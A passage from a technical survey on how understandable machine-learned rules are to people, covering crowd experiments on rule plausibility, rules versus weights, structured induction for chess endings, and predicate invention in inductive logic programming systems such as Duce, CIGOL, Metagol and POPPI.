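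These results conflict less than they seem to, because Huysmans and colleagues measured how well people could use a model, whereas the students and doctors gave their opinion of it. A doctor can apply a two-condition rule correctly and still think it a poor reason for a diagnosis.

### What makes a rule plausible

Fürnkranz and colleagues call the quality that the doctors missed plausibility. One model is more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it. Plausibility differs from comprehensibility, which depends on how accurately people apply a rule. For example, the rule "the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days" is easy to apply but implausible. Plausibility also differs from agreement with what people already know, though a rule that contradicts their knowledge is unlikely to convince them.

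Two rules learned from the mushroom data that rule-learning researchers often use allow a closer comparison. Neither covers any edible mushrooms. One classes a mushroom as poisonous if its odour is foul, and it covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms. The other requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and it covers 2,192. The odour rule takes one check instead of five, but Fürnkranz and colleagues find the longer rule more convincing because it describes what such mushrooms are like. Similarly, a trunk is enough to identify an elephant but leaves out most of what people know about elephants.

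To find out whether other people share this preference, the researchers ran five experiments with 390 crowd workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, who gave 2,958 judgments. In the main task, workers used a five-point scale to say which of two learned rules was more plausible. The two rules covered a similar number of cases, but one was usually longer. The researchers chose topics that people could follow without special knowledge but could not easily check, and told the workers not to worry about whether the rules were correct.

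The table below gives the results for length as Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1. A positive value means that people tended to prefer the longer rule. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment that also tested whether people understood the word "and".

| Subject of the rules | Rule pairs | Judgments | τ | τ with the test of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
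| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (not significant) | not reported |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (not significant) | not reported |

People did not prefer short rules in any of the four subject areas, and in two they preferred long ones. The strongest effect was for rules about mushrooms, but it rests on only ten pairs of rules, so it may be partly due to the particular mushrooms they describe.

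Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference with the conjunction fallacy. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. People may judge by resemblance instead of probability, or they may misread "and". In "he invited friends and colleagues", "and" joins two groups, but in a rule it keeps only the cases that belong to both.

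The added test required workers to notice when a rule's conditions could never all be true at once. With this test included, the share who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms. Misreading "and" therefore seems to explain part of the preference, although the harder quiz may also have selected more careful people.

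The comparison with Linda is loose, however. Adding a detail to a description of Linda can only make it less probable, but adding a condition to a rule leaves it at least as likely to be true, because "if A and B, then C" follows from "if A, then C". Preferring the longer rule need not be a mistake, unless the reader also thinks it covers more cases.

People made a clearer error when they were told how well each rule had performed. In one pair of rules for badly rated films, the short rule, "English-language films", matched 995 films, of which 52% had bad ratings. The long rule added "released in 2010" and matched 55 films, of which 53% had bad ratings. With so few films, the 53% has a standard error of nearly seven percentage points, so the one-point difference is well within chance. Across 32 such pairs, people favoured the rule with the higher percentage (τ = 0.24) but were not significantly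 influenced by the number of films it matched. Longer rules tend to have higher percentages based on fewer cases, so printing these figures beside the rules may make readers favour the less reliable ones.

People also found a rule about cities more plausible when other workers had given its most relevant condition a higher relevance rating (τ = 0.31). One convincing condition may be enough to make people accept a rule, and a long rule has more chances to include one. The researchers also tested whether people favour conditions they recognise, but found no significant effect. They estimated familiarity from the number and importance of links to the matching Wikipedia articles.

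A rule can also become more plausible without any change in what it does. Readers in earlier work by the same group trusted rules more when the conditions belonged together, as when "European capital of culture" was paired with "many book publishers" rather than "many airlines". Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a learner that favours such combinations with no significant loss of accuracy. In one dataset, latitude with longitude separates mainland France from its overseas departments, and so does latitude with population. Both rules sort the departments in the same way, but an auditor who relied on plausibility would accept the geographical pair and question the other because it reads less well.

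The crowd workers were not experts, and the experiments prevented them from checking the rules against what they knew. Specialists might find extra conditions less persuasive, or they might insist on them, as Kononenko's doctors did.

### Rules compared with weights

Weights are the usual alternative to rules when a model has to be readable. Each feature has a weight, which the reader multiplies by the feature's value, and the sign of the total decides the class. Earlier comparisons had disagreed about whether rules or weights help people more, and Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested this in *Rules or Weights?*. They trained neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six features, then fitted a small decision tree and a set of weights to imitate each network. Of their 340 participants, some saw the tree, some the weights, and some a random mixture of the two. Each participant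 predicted the network's answer in 40 cases, then in 40 more tried to flip the answer by changing one feature. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others.

With the tree in view, people correctly predicted 78.7% of the network's answers for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. With the tree hidden, accuracy fell to 63.9% for both. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. People working from memory did better on wine with the weights (72.3%) than with the tree, but when the explanation was in view, people did worse on mushrooms with the weights (65.6%) than with the tree.

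Interviews with 24 other people suggest why the tree was harder to remember. To follow it from memory, a person needs the right feature and threshold at each branch, and one participant compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. People given weights could ignore the arithmetic and remember that, for example, a wide mushroom suggests one answer and a tall one the other. The tree had an advantage on the mushroom data, which contained more relationships that a weighted sum cannot express.

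Even with the tree on the screen, people made many mistakes. Both forms agreed with the network in 90% of the test cases, so anyone who followed the visible tree perfectly would have scored about 90%. The trees had only two or three levels, and results did not differ significantly between the smaller and larger ones. Another 300 people had failed a simple comprehension check and did not take part, so the participants were the more capable readers.

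Flipping the model's answer was much harder. For wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with the tree, while for mushrooms success did not differ significantly between the forms. Misreading does not explain all of the failures. A tree that imitates a network can put its threshold in a different place from the network's own boundary, so someone who moves a wine's value just past the tree's threshold can fail the task despite understanding the tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found signs of this in their simulations, where larger changes succeeded more often.

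### A tree that imitates a game player

Readers face a similar task when a decision tree imitates a program that plays a video game. In *ReShap* (2026), Qian, Guo and Zhao trained neural networks to play Ms. Pac-Man and fitted trees to the networks' moves. One tree scored almost exactly as well as the network it copied. The researchers then showed 50 people this kind of tree with four situations from the game and asked which move the tree would choose. They recorded accuracy and response time, and at the end asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 5.

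The tree's conditions test 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. These are labelled only F1 to F16, with no mention of ghosts, pellets or walls. In one worked example, F13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so the reader goes right. The reader then goes left twice, because F7 is 0, which is below 1.97, and F11 is 11.71, which is below 20.08, and arrives at action 7. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension. A high comprehensibility score would support them, but the participants only had to compare numbers, so they could have predicted every move correctly without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man was chasing a pellet or running from a ghost.

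## What happens when an intermediate concept is left out

Without a predicate for parent, the grandparent rule takes four clauses instead of three, which hardly matters to a reader. The difference soon matters for more distant ancestors, because each generation doubles the number of combinations of mothers and fathers that the rule has to list.

### How fast rules grow

A chain of k steps leads to an ancestor k generations back. Each step goes through a mother or a father, so there are 2ᵏ possible chains. A learner that has only `mother` and `father` needs a clause with k conditions for each chain. With `parent`, it needs one such clause, plus two short clauses that define `parent`.

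| Generations back | Clauses without `parent` | Conditions without `parent` | Clauses with `parent` | Conditions with `parent` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 160 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 3 | 12 |

In logic programming, unfolding means replacing a concept with its definition wherever it occurs. If a clause mentions a concept m times and the concept's definition has d clauses, unfolding turns that clause into dᵐ clauses. The number of clauses therefore stays the same when the definition has a single clause, but grows quickly when the concept covers several alternatives and a rule uses it repeatedly.

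Someone who read all 1,024 clauses would probably notice that they cover every combination of mothers and fathers. But if the training data contained no example of one combination, the learner might produce only 1,023 clauses, and the reader would have to find the gap among more than 10,000 conditions. In the version with `parent`, the same gap could arise only if the two-line definition of `parent` was wrong.

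Parity is harder for the reader because the long version gives little hint of the concept behind it. A string of ten bits has odd parity if it contains an odd number of ones, as half of the 1,024 possible strings do. A rule that refers only to the bits needs a separate clause for each of these 512 strings, and every clause must mention all ten bits. A clause that left one out would also cover the string with that bit flipped, which has even parity. The whole rule therefore has 5,120 literals. A decision tree is also large, since it has to test every bit on every path and so has 1,024 leaves.

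The rule becomes short if the learner can keep track of whether the number of ones so far is odd:

```
odd_2 :- bit_1, not bit_2.
odd_2 :- not bit_1, bit_2.
odd_3 :- odd_2, not bit_3.
odd_3 :- not odd_2, bit_3.
```

The definitions continue in the same way up to `odd_10`. Each of the nine has four literals on the right-hand side, for a total of 36. A reader with the 512 clauses can classify any string by looking for its clause, but may never realise that the classification depends on the number of ones.

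### Terms that shorten a theory and terms it cannot do without

A learner can express the same rules without `parent` or `odd_2`, but they will be longer. Any term can be removed this way if its definition does not refer back to itself, because the process of replacing it with its definition eventually ends. A recursive term may be impossible to remove.

Suppose a family trust pays every living descendant of its founder, and a learner has to find this rule from facts about who is whose parent, who founded the trust and who is alive. With a predicate for descendant, the rule is short:

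```
beneficiary(X) :- living(X), descendant(X).
descendant(X) :- parent(Y,X), founder(Y).
descendant(X) :- parent(Y,X), descendant(Y).
```

Without the concept `descendant`, the learner needs one clause for the founder's living children, another for living grandchildren, another for living great-grandchildren, and so on indefinitely. Defining a `beneficiary` recursively as a living person with a parent who is a beneficiary does not help, because it leaves out everyone whose parent in the founder's line has died. If the family in the data extends five generations below the founder, five clauses fit the data perfectly but wrongly exclude the sixth generation from the trust.

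In mathematical logic, adding predicates can make it possible to express a theory with a finite set of axioms. In 1952 Stephen Kleene proved a result of this kind for first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some" and predicates) without a built-in sign for equality. If a computer could list all of a theory's consequences, then some finite set of axioms, which may use additional predicates, has exactly the same consequences in the original vocabulary. In 1958 William Craig and Robert Vaught proved a stronger version that also covers logic with equality, for theories that hold only in infinite domains. Any structure that satisfies the original theory also satisfies the new axioms once the additional predicates are given suitable meanings.

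Charles Ling applied this to inductive logic programming in 1991. He called a new term necessary if no finite theory can be written in the given vocabulary without it, and useful if it only makes the theory shorter. `Descendant` is necessary for the trust's rule, while `parent` is useful but not necessary for defining grandparents.

In practice, whether an intermediate concept is necessary also depends on what rules the learner is allowed to write. If a learner can put at most five conditions in a clause, it cannot state the parity rule directly in terms of the bits, so it needs the chained definitions. In 1995, Irene Stahl proved that under some such restrictions, adding new predicates never lets a learner succeed where it had failed, and she characterised the languages in which it can.

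Kleene's theorem does not guarantee that the additional predicates will help a reader understand the theory. His general construction uses them to describe the formulas of the old theory and what makes them true, so the finite theory need not contain anything like `descendant`. A new predicate also cannot make up for missing facts, such as the marriages in the earlier example of `husband-of`.

### Chess rules that experts could not follow

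Chess endgames were an early test of what a learner produces from good low-level features without higher-level concepts. With only three or four pieces on the board, a computer can work out the correct result of every position, so researchers can check a learned rule completely. In the late 1970s Ross Quinlan developed ID3, a program that learns decision trees, and applied it to endings with king and rook against king and knight. ID3 builds a tree from a small set of positions, looks for other positions that the tree gets wrong, adds some of them to the set and starts again, until it finds no more mistakes.

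Shapiro (1983) reports in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* that Quinlan's trees ran five times more efficiently than the best rules people had written. However, chess experts had difficulty understanding the trees, which Ai attributes to the trees' complexity.

Decision trees are hard to understand partly because they can repeat the same tests on several branches. Gaines (1995) converted an ID3 tree for a rook-against-knight chess problem into rules that repeat the same three tests, then factored out the shared part. This shortens the text but leaves the shared tests without a name, and a chess player still has to work out what they mean as a group.

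Rules written by people can be just as hard to understand as rules learned from data. In 1977 D. Beal wrote a table of 48 rules that decides whether White wins with king and pawn against king. Shapiro describes it as correct, compact and exceptionally fast, but completely opaque.

A correct program can still fall outside Michie's human window, either because it calculates too much or because it stores too much. Michie (1982) compared three programs for recognising patterns in the rook-against-knight ending: a hand-written one that relied heavily on calculation, a look-up table of 428 feature combinations, and a decision tree produced by ID3. Chess masters recognise these patterns easily, but Michie considered them effectively impossible to program.

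The ending with king and pawn against king shows how far apart the extremes are. One question in this ending is whether the pawn can safely run to the last rank while its own king stays put. A simple search answers this by looking up to nine half-moves ahead and examining as many as 30,000 positions. A table for the whole ending, with Black to move, has 83,622 entries. Shapiro obtained a tree that answers the question with only eight tests, such as whether the black king can capture the pawn immediately. When he left out two tests for rare cases, the tree was still right in 99.998% of positions. He suggested that for harder problems it might be better to accept a few such errors to keep the rule within the human window.

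In 1983 Danny Kopec and Michie warned the European Commission, in *Mismatch between Machine Representations and Human Concepts*, that automation can be dangerous when its workings do not match the way its operators think. Shapiro retells an example that Kopec had used the year before. In 1975 productivity fell abruptly at a Dutch steel mill where Hoogovens had recently installed a highly automated control system. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the theory behind the control programs. They intervened only when something was clearly going wrong, which was too late, and the mill's output fell below that of plants with traditional controls. The case illustrates the harm that can result when operators do not understand a system, though engineers, not a learning algorithm, produced these programs.

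### Giving the learner named subproblems

Shapiro, who worked with Michie in Edinburgh, wanted learned rules that a person could understand and check by applying them mentally to any case. In his method, structured induction, a human expert repeatedly divides the problem into subproblems until a programmer can easily write code for every remaining test. ID3 then learns a small decision tree from examples for each of the lowest subproblems. Each finished tree gets a meaningful name and becomes a single test in the tree above it, and the process repeats until it reaches the original question.

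The main trial was an ending with White's king and pawn against Black's king and rook. It is White's move, and the pawn is on a7, one square from promotion. The ending has 209,718 legal positions, and the task is to decide whether White can force a win. None of the chess books Shapiro consulted covered it.

Since the pawn is about to become a queen, White can fail to win only if Black can stop or delay the promotion, or win the new queen at once. The expert divided the problem accordingly. The top tree tests, among other things, whether White can safely capture the rook, whether a black piece controls the promotion square and whether Black has a useful way to delay the promotion. A separate tree determines whether such a delay exists, using further trees for threatened checkmates, checks and double attacks.

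In one position White's king is on g8, and Black has a king on c7 and a rook on d4. If White's pawn promotes on a8, the rook moves to d8, where Black's king protects it, and attacks White's king and new queen together. The program can report this in its own terms because each test and subproblem comes with a question in English. Its combined answers are that the black king controls the point where the two lines of attack meet, so there is a good delay because of a double attack, and White therefore does not win. Shapiro showed Kopec, a US national master, three formats for these reports. Kopec preferred the shortest, which omits tests that did not affect the result.

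Once the structured solution was complete, Shapiro let ID3 learn ordinary single trees from all the low-level tests.

| | Named subproblems | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples needed | 61 | 175 |
| Number of trees | 9, on four levels | 1 |
| Nodes, including verdicts | 108 in all | 95.6 (average of 50 runs) |
| Positions classified correctly | 100% | 100% |

The structured version has more nodes in total than the single trees, but the named concepts kept each part small, with no more than seven tests in any tree. The single trees also took about 15% less computation to run. A learner that favours the smallest or fastest correct rule would therefore have discarded the concepts.

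The concepts helped the learner to generalise. When Shapiro gave ID3 the 61 examples that had sufficed for the structured solution but removed the subproblems, 66 trees were right in only 72% of positions on average. Calling every position a win would be right in 62%. The trees were also larger, with about 154 nodes. Shapiro estimated that the expert's structure was worth about 114 examples. Some of this gap may be specific to ID3, which had to choose among 36 tests at once rather than a few. But the comparison also favours the single trees, because they used tests that people had devised for the subproblems. Shapiro did not know how he would have found adequate tests otherwise.

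The names also helped in finding mistakes. The first version took four weeks and misclassified 1,918 positions. Kopec then supplied positions intended to break the rules, and after another six weeks only 15 errors were left. A complete table of correct results then became available, and correcting all 15 took two hours with the help of the printed explanations. Similarly subtle errors had previously taken about twenty times as long. The table must have saved some of that time, since it identified the misclassified positions. But an expert can also see where the reasoning goes wrong from an explanation that names each subproblem, and not from a bare verdict.

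A small tree can still be hard to understand if its tests are complex. For king and pawn against king, the structured trees had at most 20 nodes, but Shapiro found them harder to understand than those for the rook ending. He had developed them against a database, and when a test failed on a position, he often patched it until it worked. This made the tests "cumbersome and internally opaque". For the rook ending, he followed the experts' definitions more closely. When one test grew to 55 lines of code, he turned it into a subproblem with five tests, none longer than 21 lines. The new version had 61 lines in total, but he considered it easier to follow.

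The program could also classify a position correctly for a reason that no chess player would give. It correctly classified two positions in which White was already checkmated as not winning for White. But in one of them, the reason it gave was a delay caused by the white king being on a8, because it applied that test before the test for checkmate. Shapiro proposed letting experts specify the order of certain tests.

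He ranked the structured rules as good or excellent for human understanding and the single trees as poor. These are his own judgements, and the experts whose approval he reports had helped to build the rules. He thought the finished rules could serve as a tutorial on the ending. This is plausible, but testing it would require players who had not seen the rules before.

### A game strategy with and without pairs

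Ai ran such a test on a much simpler game. The first trials used noughts and crosses, and explanations showed no consistent benefit for university students, schoolchildren or online workers. Many of the adults already played well, and the schoolchildren seemed to find the information too much. The researchers therefore disguised the game. In the Island Game, two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, each territory with one or more resources. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three examples of the same resource. Each winning line in noughts and crosses corresponds to an island or a resource, so the strategy is the same, but players can no longer see the lines.

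Two ILP systems learned how to win. The first, MIGO, had predicates only for making a move and for recognising a won position. The second, MIPlain, also had `number_of_pairs`, which counts how often a player holds two of the three places in a line while the third is empty. For a win in two moves, MIGO learned the following rule, shown with `safe_move` in place of a machine-made name:

```
win_2(A,B) :- safe_move(A,B), not(safe_move(B,C)).
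safe_move(A,B) :- move(A,B), not(win_1(B,C)).
```

Here A is the position before the move and B the position after it. The program tells the player to choose a move that leaves the opponent without an immediate win and without any reply that prevents the player's own win. To apply it, a person has to go through the opponent's replies one by one. With the auxiliary definition unfolded, MIPlain's rule is:

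```
win_2(A,B) :- move(A,B), number_of_pairs(B,x,2), number_of_pairs(B,o,0).
```

The move should leave the player with exactly two pairs and the opponent with none, which the player can check by looking at a single position. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player wins with the other. With the extra predicate, the player looks for a pattern already on the board instead of searching through future moves.

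Ai's "cognitive window" sets two conditions for an explanation to help. First, if people find a rule by searching among possible rules, there must not be more candidates than they can manage. By Ai's formula, each additional clause in the Island Game multiplies the number of candidates by 32, so there are about a thousand programs with two clauses, a million with four and 34 billion with seven. A rule beyond people's limit should do harm, because they will learn only part of it. Second, applying the rule must take clearly less mental work than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game, or the explanation will bring no benefit. The researchers estimate this work by counting the symbols a program handles while it runs.

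In the main experiment, 90 people learned the game and the idea of a pair online. They chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine, and then chose moves in 15 more. During training, everyone saw the correct answers, and half also received explanations in words and pictures based on MIPlain's rules. The analysis covers 58 people with middling initial scores, 29 in each group, to exclude those who had little left to learn or who struggled with the interface.

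| Moves needed to win | MIPlain's rule in words | Result for players with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One | Make a move that wins | No significant difference |
| Two | Make exactly two pairs and leave the opponent none | Better than players without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Make exactly one pair, so that the opponent has to block it, and be able to win in two from there | Worse after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

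This pattern fits the two conditions. For a win in one move, MIGO and MIPlain learned the same rule, so the explanation saved no work. The rule for two moves is short and avoids a search. The rule for three moves also takes less work to apply than MIGO's version, but it has seven clauses when written out in full. A player who remembers only "make one pair" may choose a pair that does not lead to a win.

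The agreement is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. The researchers estimated people's limits, two clauses for the online players and four for a group of students, from what participants in these same experiments wrote about their strategies, so the harm at three moves does not test those limits independently. The harm is better supported than the benefit, because its p-value of 0.005 would survive a standard correction for comparing three depths of win, while the benefit's 0.028 would not. The student group adds almost nothing, since the analysis included only nine students, only two of whom had learned without explanations.

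The players' written descriptions of three-move wins support the same conclusion. None of the 86 met the researchers' standard for high quality, whether or not the player had seen explanations. For two-move wins, three of the 70 descriptions from online players met it, two of them from people who had seen explanations. An earlier ILP system for chess endings limited definitions to about seven clauses, based on a well-known estimate of short-term memory capacity. These descriptions suggest that this limit may be too high for rules that people have to learn in a few minutes.

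The experiment does not measure what happens when the concept of a pair is missing, because both groups learned the concept before they started and nobody received an explanation of MIGO's version. By Ai's measure, that version takes more work for wins in two or three moves, but the prediction that people would do worse with it remains untested.

### Teaching the subconcept first

Ai suggested dividing a difficult strategy into smaller pieces and teaching them one at a time. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* tested this idea with merge sort, a method of putting things in order. Its subconcept is merging, which combines two ordered rows into one. A person compares the first items of the two rows, moves the smaller to a new row and repeats this until one row is empty, then adds the rest of the other. To sort a whole collection, the person treats each item as a row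 of one and merges rows in pairs until a single row remains. Sorting eight items this way takes at most 17 comparisons, while comparing every item with every other takes 28.

A modified version of the ILP system Metagol learned the method in the same order. It first learned a predicate called `merger` and then used it to define `sorter`. The system had to account for running time as well as program length. Otherwise it might have chosen a shorter program that needs more comparisons.

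The participants were online workers with no background in programming, who sorted pictures of fruit by weighing them against each other on a balance. Those who learned to merge before they learned to sort understood sorting better than those who learned in the opposite order. Several of the participants' strategies resembled known algorithms that split a problem into parts and combine the results, although nobody had taught them the complete method. Some participants also saw explanations based on the learned rules, and they adapted their strategies and performed better.

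The researchers explain this result with the same reasoning as the cognitive window. Someone who already knows how to merge has to find only the few steps that turn merging into sorting, so they have fewer possible rules to consider than someone who starts with sorting and has to discover merging and those steps at once. The researchers formally claim only that the order matters for some pairs of tasks, and one pair is enough to establish this. Merging is an unusually convenient subconcept, because people can practise it by itself and see whether they have succeeded. The researchers chose it, just as Shapiro's experts chose the subproblems in chess and Ai's team supplied the concept of a pair.

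## How learning systems invent missing terms

Shapiro's readable chess rules depended on an expert who had already divided the ending into subproblems. Muggleton (1987), in *Duce, an Oracle-Based Approach to Constructive Induction*, tried to give that job to a program. Duce looks for new concepts in the examples and proposes them to a person, who names each one or turns it down. Later systems invent predicates without asking anybody. They often find shorter rules this way, but a reader may not recognise a concept that helps the search.

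### Concepts proposed to an expert

Duce starts with many narrow rules, each describing an example, and rewrites them to take up less space. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, illustrate its six kinds of rewriting with small cases, such as these two rules about cities:

```
city :- million_people, parks, palace, cathedral.
city :- million_people, parks, castle.
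```

Duce keeps the shared conditions and moves the others into a new predicate:

```
city :- million_people, parks, new.
new :- palace, cathedral.
new :- castle.
```

It then prompts the user to name `new`, and in this case the user calls it "sights". A user who sees no concept in `new` can reject it.

Some of Duce's other operations generalise instead of inventing terms. From a large fish with gills, fins and scales and a small one with gills, scales and a tail, Duce may suggest that anything with gills and scales is a fish. Two examples can't show whether this is right, so Duce also asks the user.

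Duce rewrites rules only if doing so reduces the number of symbols, counting one for each rule's conclusion and one for each condition. Merging r rules that share c conditions saves (r − 1)c − 2 symbols. The two city rules share two conditions, so merging them saves nothing, and Duce would need a third such rule to propose "sights".

Muggleton's main trial used Shapiro's ending, with king and pawn on a7 against king and rook. Duce received 3,196 examples, and two specialists in computer chess, Ivan Bratko and Tim Niblett, answered its questions. Its hierarchy resembled the one Shapiro and Kopec had built by hand, but was about ten times as large. Bratko found the new concepts meaningful, but his judgment is weaker evidence because he had helped decide which concepts Duce could keep. Niblett had also published with Shapiro on learning chess endings, so his answers may have steered Duce towards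 a structure he already knew.

In a second trial, Duce learned to recognise a dysfunction of the left parietal lobe in children with learning disabilities. It learned from 227 cases, each with the results of about 100 yes-or-no tests, and from a neuropsychologist's answers to its 53 questions. The finished rules agreed with his diagnosis in 43 of 48 new cases. He had also diagnosed the training cases, so this agreement shows that the rules reproduced his judgement, but not that his judgement was correct.

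### Running deduction backwards

Duce's rules have no variables, so they cannot express a relation such as grandparent. Muggleton and Buntine (1988) extended the method to relations in a system called CIGOL, described in *Machine Invention of First Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution*. Resolution is the step of deduction that combines two clauses into a third. For example, it combines "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Y's mother" and "X is a parent of Y if X is Y's mother" into "X is a grandparent of Y if X is the mother of Y's mother". Inverse resolution starts from the derived clause and looks for clauses that could have produced it. Muggleton traces the idea of induction as inverted deduction to the nineteenth-century economist Stanley Jevons.

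Take two of the four clauses for grandparent, which differ in one condition:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
```

Inverse resolution can merge them and put the difference into a new predicate:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- inv(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
inv(X,Z) :- mother(X,Z).
inv(X,Z) :- father(X,Z).
```

The other two clauses end in `father(Z,Y)`. Replacing their first condition with `inv` makes them identical, so one can be deleted. This leaves two clauses for grandparent, one ending in `mother(Z,Y)` and the other in `father(Z,Y)`. Replacing these last conditions with `inv` as well gives the familiar three-clause program.

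The first merger lengthens the program from 12 literals to 13, and the later steps shorten it to 10 and then 7. A search that accepted only steps that shorten the program would therefore never find `parent` by this route. Michie and Hayes-Michie mention work on judging the reduction in length over several steps together.

Replacing `mother` with `inv` can also make a rule too general. Suppose the learner had been defining *maternal* grandparent. The two clauses above would then be the whole definition, and the first merger would still be correct. But if the learner then replaced `mother(Z,Y)` with `inv(Z,Y)`, it would count a father's parents as maternal grandparents. Unless the learner had a negative example to test the new program on, only someone who knew the concept could catch the error.

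CIGOL relied on such a person. In a session that Michie and Hayes-Michie reproduce, the user enters two illegal chess positions. Both have the white rook on h1 and the kings touching diagonally, on c4 and d5 in the first and on c5 and d6 in the second. CIGOL first suggests that any position with the rook on h1 and the kings on the c and d files is illegal, and the user rejects this. CIGOL then moves the ranks of the two kings into a new predicate, `p39`, and prompts the user for a name. The user types "adjacent". So far `p39` is only a list of two pairs, (4,5) and (5,6), which would fit "one rank lower" equally well. When the researchers ran a version that accepted every suggestion automatically, it usually added incorrect generalisations to its programs.

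### Filling in templates

Metagol, the system that learned the rules for the chemistry experiment, invents predicates without consulting anyone, but a person must first supply it with templates for clauses. Two are enough for grandparent:

```
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).
P(A,B) :- Q(A,B).
```

Here P, Q and R are blanks for predicates. Metagol tries to prove the positive examples and fills in the blanks as it goes. On the Simpson tree it first looks for a single clause, but each clause it can write in terms of mothers and fathers covers at most two of the eight examples. It then allows a second clause and a new symbol, `inv`, and fails again. With three clauses it can succeed like this:

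1. To prove that Jacqueline is Bart's grandparent, Metagol fills the first template with `inv` twice. It now needs someone who links Jacqueline to Bart through `inv`.
2. It fills the second template to get `inv(A,B) :- mother(A,B)`. This leads from Jacqueline to Marge and from Marge to Bart, which completes the proof.
3. For Abe and Bart, it reuses the first clause but gets stuck, since Abe is nobody's mother. It fills the second template again, this time with `father`.

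The three clauses also cover the other six examples and none of the 56 negative ones.

The templates determine which concepts Metagol can invent. With only the first template, it could still find the four-clause program, but it could not define `parent`, because "mother or father" requires the second. In *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, Cropper and Morel (2021) call the need for templates the method's main limitation, because a user who supplies the wrong ones may get no solution.

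### Learning from failed programs

Popper, a newer ILP system, needs no templates. It generates candidate programs, tests them on the examples and uses each failure to rule out other candidates. Cropper and Morel added predicate invention to it and called the result POPPI.

Suppose the first candidate says that X is a grandparent of Y if X is Y's mother. This clause covers four wrong pairs, and adding other clauses can't remove them, so POPPI rules out every program that contains it. The mother-of-a-mother clause covers no wrong pairs, but it covers only two of the eight examples. Adding conditions can't make it cover more, so POPPI skips every version with extra conditions, although the clause may still be part of a larger program. When no candidates of a given length remain, POPPI allows one more literal, so it reaches the seven-literal program with `inv` before the 12-literal program without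 it.

Inventing predicates required a change to how Popper rules out programs. If a candidate covers no positive examples, Popper can also exclude it from larger programs, provided that no clause in them relies on another. But an invented predicate only works when another clause uses it, so an incomplete definition can cover no positive examples until the rest is added. POPPI therefore checks which clauses depend on each other before it discards anything.

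Cropper and Morel tested POPPI on problems chosen to benefit from invention. In one, a robot on a grid has to learn to move a certain number of squares to the right, with a single predicate, `right`, for one step. For 16 steps, a plan without invention needs 17 literals, while POPPI can manage with ten:

```
f(A,B) :- inv(A,C), inv(C,D), inv(D,E), inv(E,B).
inv(A,B) :- right(A,C), right(C,D), right(D,E), right(E,B).
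```

POPPI learned such plans much faster than Popper, but part of the gap comes from the experiment's settings. The researchers allowed at most five conditions in a clause, so Popper could not write the longer plans, and they recorded each failure as taking the full two minutes. Popper still found no solution in time when they raised the limit to 24.

On ten list-processing puzzles where invention shouldn't help, POPPI and Popper were almost equally accurate, but POPPI was usually slower. Cropper and Morel write that POPPI's learning time was always less than double Popper's, but in their own figures POPPI took 0.7 seconds to learn to check whether an item is in a list, and Popper took 0.2. The largest absolute difference was on finding duplicates, where POPPI took 91 seconds and Popper took 48. POPPI also repeats work, because it doesn't detect that "two steps by the invented predicate,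 then two single steps" fails for the same reason as the same moves in another order.

### The cost of a new symbol

A simple count shows why invention is expensive and why it can still pay. Suppose a learner has m templates with at most j conditions each, and p predicates to fill them with. It can choose the template for a clause in m ways. The clause has at most 1 + j blanks, one for the conclusion and j for the conditions, and each can take any of the p predicates. That gives up to m·p^(1+j) clauses, and for a program of n clauses,

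(m·p^(1+j))ⁿ = mⁿ·p^((1+j)n)

This is an upper bound because it counts reorderings of the same clauses as different programs and treats templates with fewer than j conditions as if they had j. Metagol's two templates for grandparent give m = 2 and j = 2. Without invention, the three predicates are *mother*, *father* and *grandparent*.

| Search | Predicates | Clauses | Candidate programs, at most | Includes a correct one |
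|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invention | 3 | 3 | 157,464 | No |
| No invention | 3 | 4 | 8,503,056 | Yes |
| One new symbol | 4 | 3 | 2,097,152 | Yes |
| Two new symbols | 5 | 3 | 15,625,000 | Yes |

The first new symbol makes the three-clause search about 13 times larger, but it removes the need for a fourth clause, so the learner has about a quarter as many programs to consider as it would without invention. A second symbol isn't needed here and would make the search more than seven times as large, but the learner can't tell in advance how many symbols it will need.

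The system must also decide how many arguments a new predicate takes. CIGOL gets this from the examples, so `p39` has two arguments because the two positions differ in two ranks. Metagol's templates fix the number, while POPPI tries every number up to a maximum. Cropper and Morel allowed six variables in a clause, so there are six ways to fill a condition's arguments if it has one, 36 if it has two and 216 if it has three. Their experiments used no more than two, to keep the comparison with Metagol fair. A new predicate with one argument would not be enough to define grandparent, because "Jacqueline is a parent" doesn't identify Marge as her child.

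The order of the arguments is also open. This program gives the same answers as the usual one and has the same seven literals:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- inv(Z,X), inv(Y,Z).
inv(Y,X) :- mother(X,Y).
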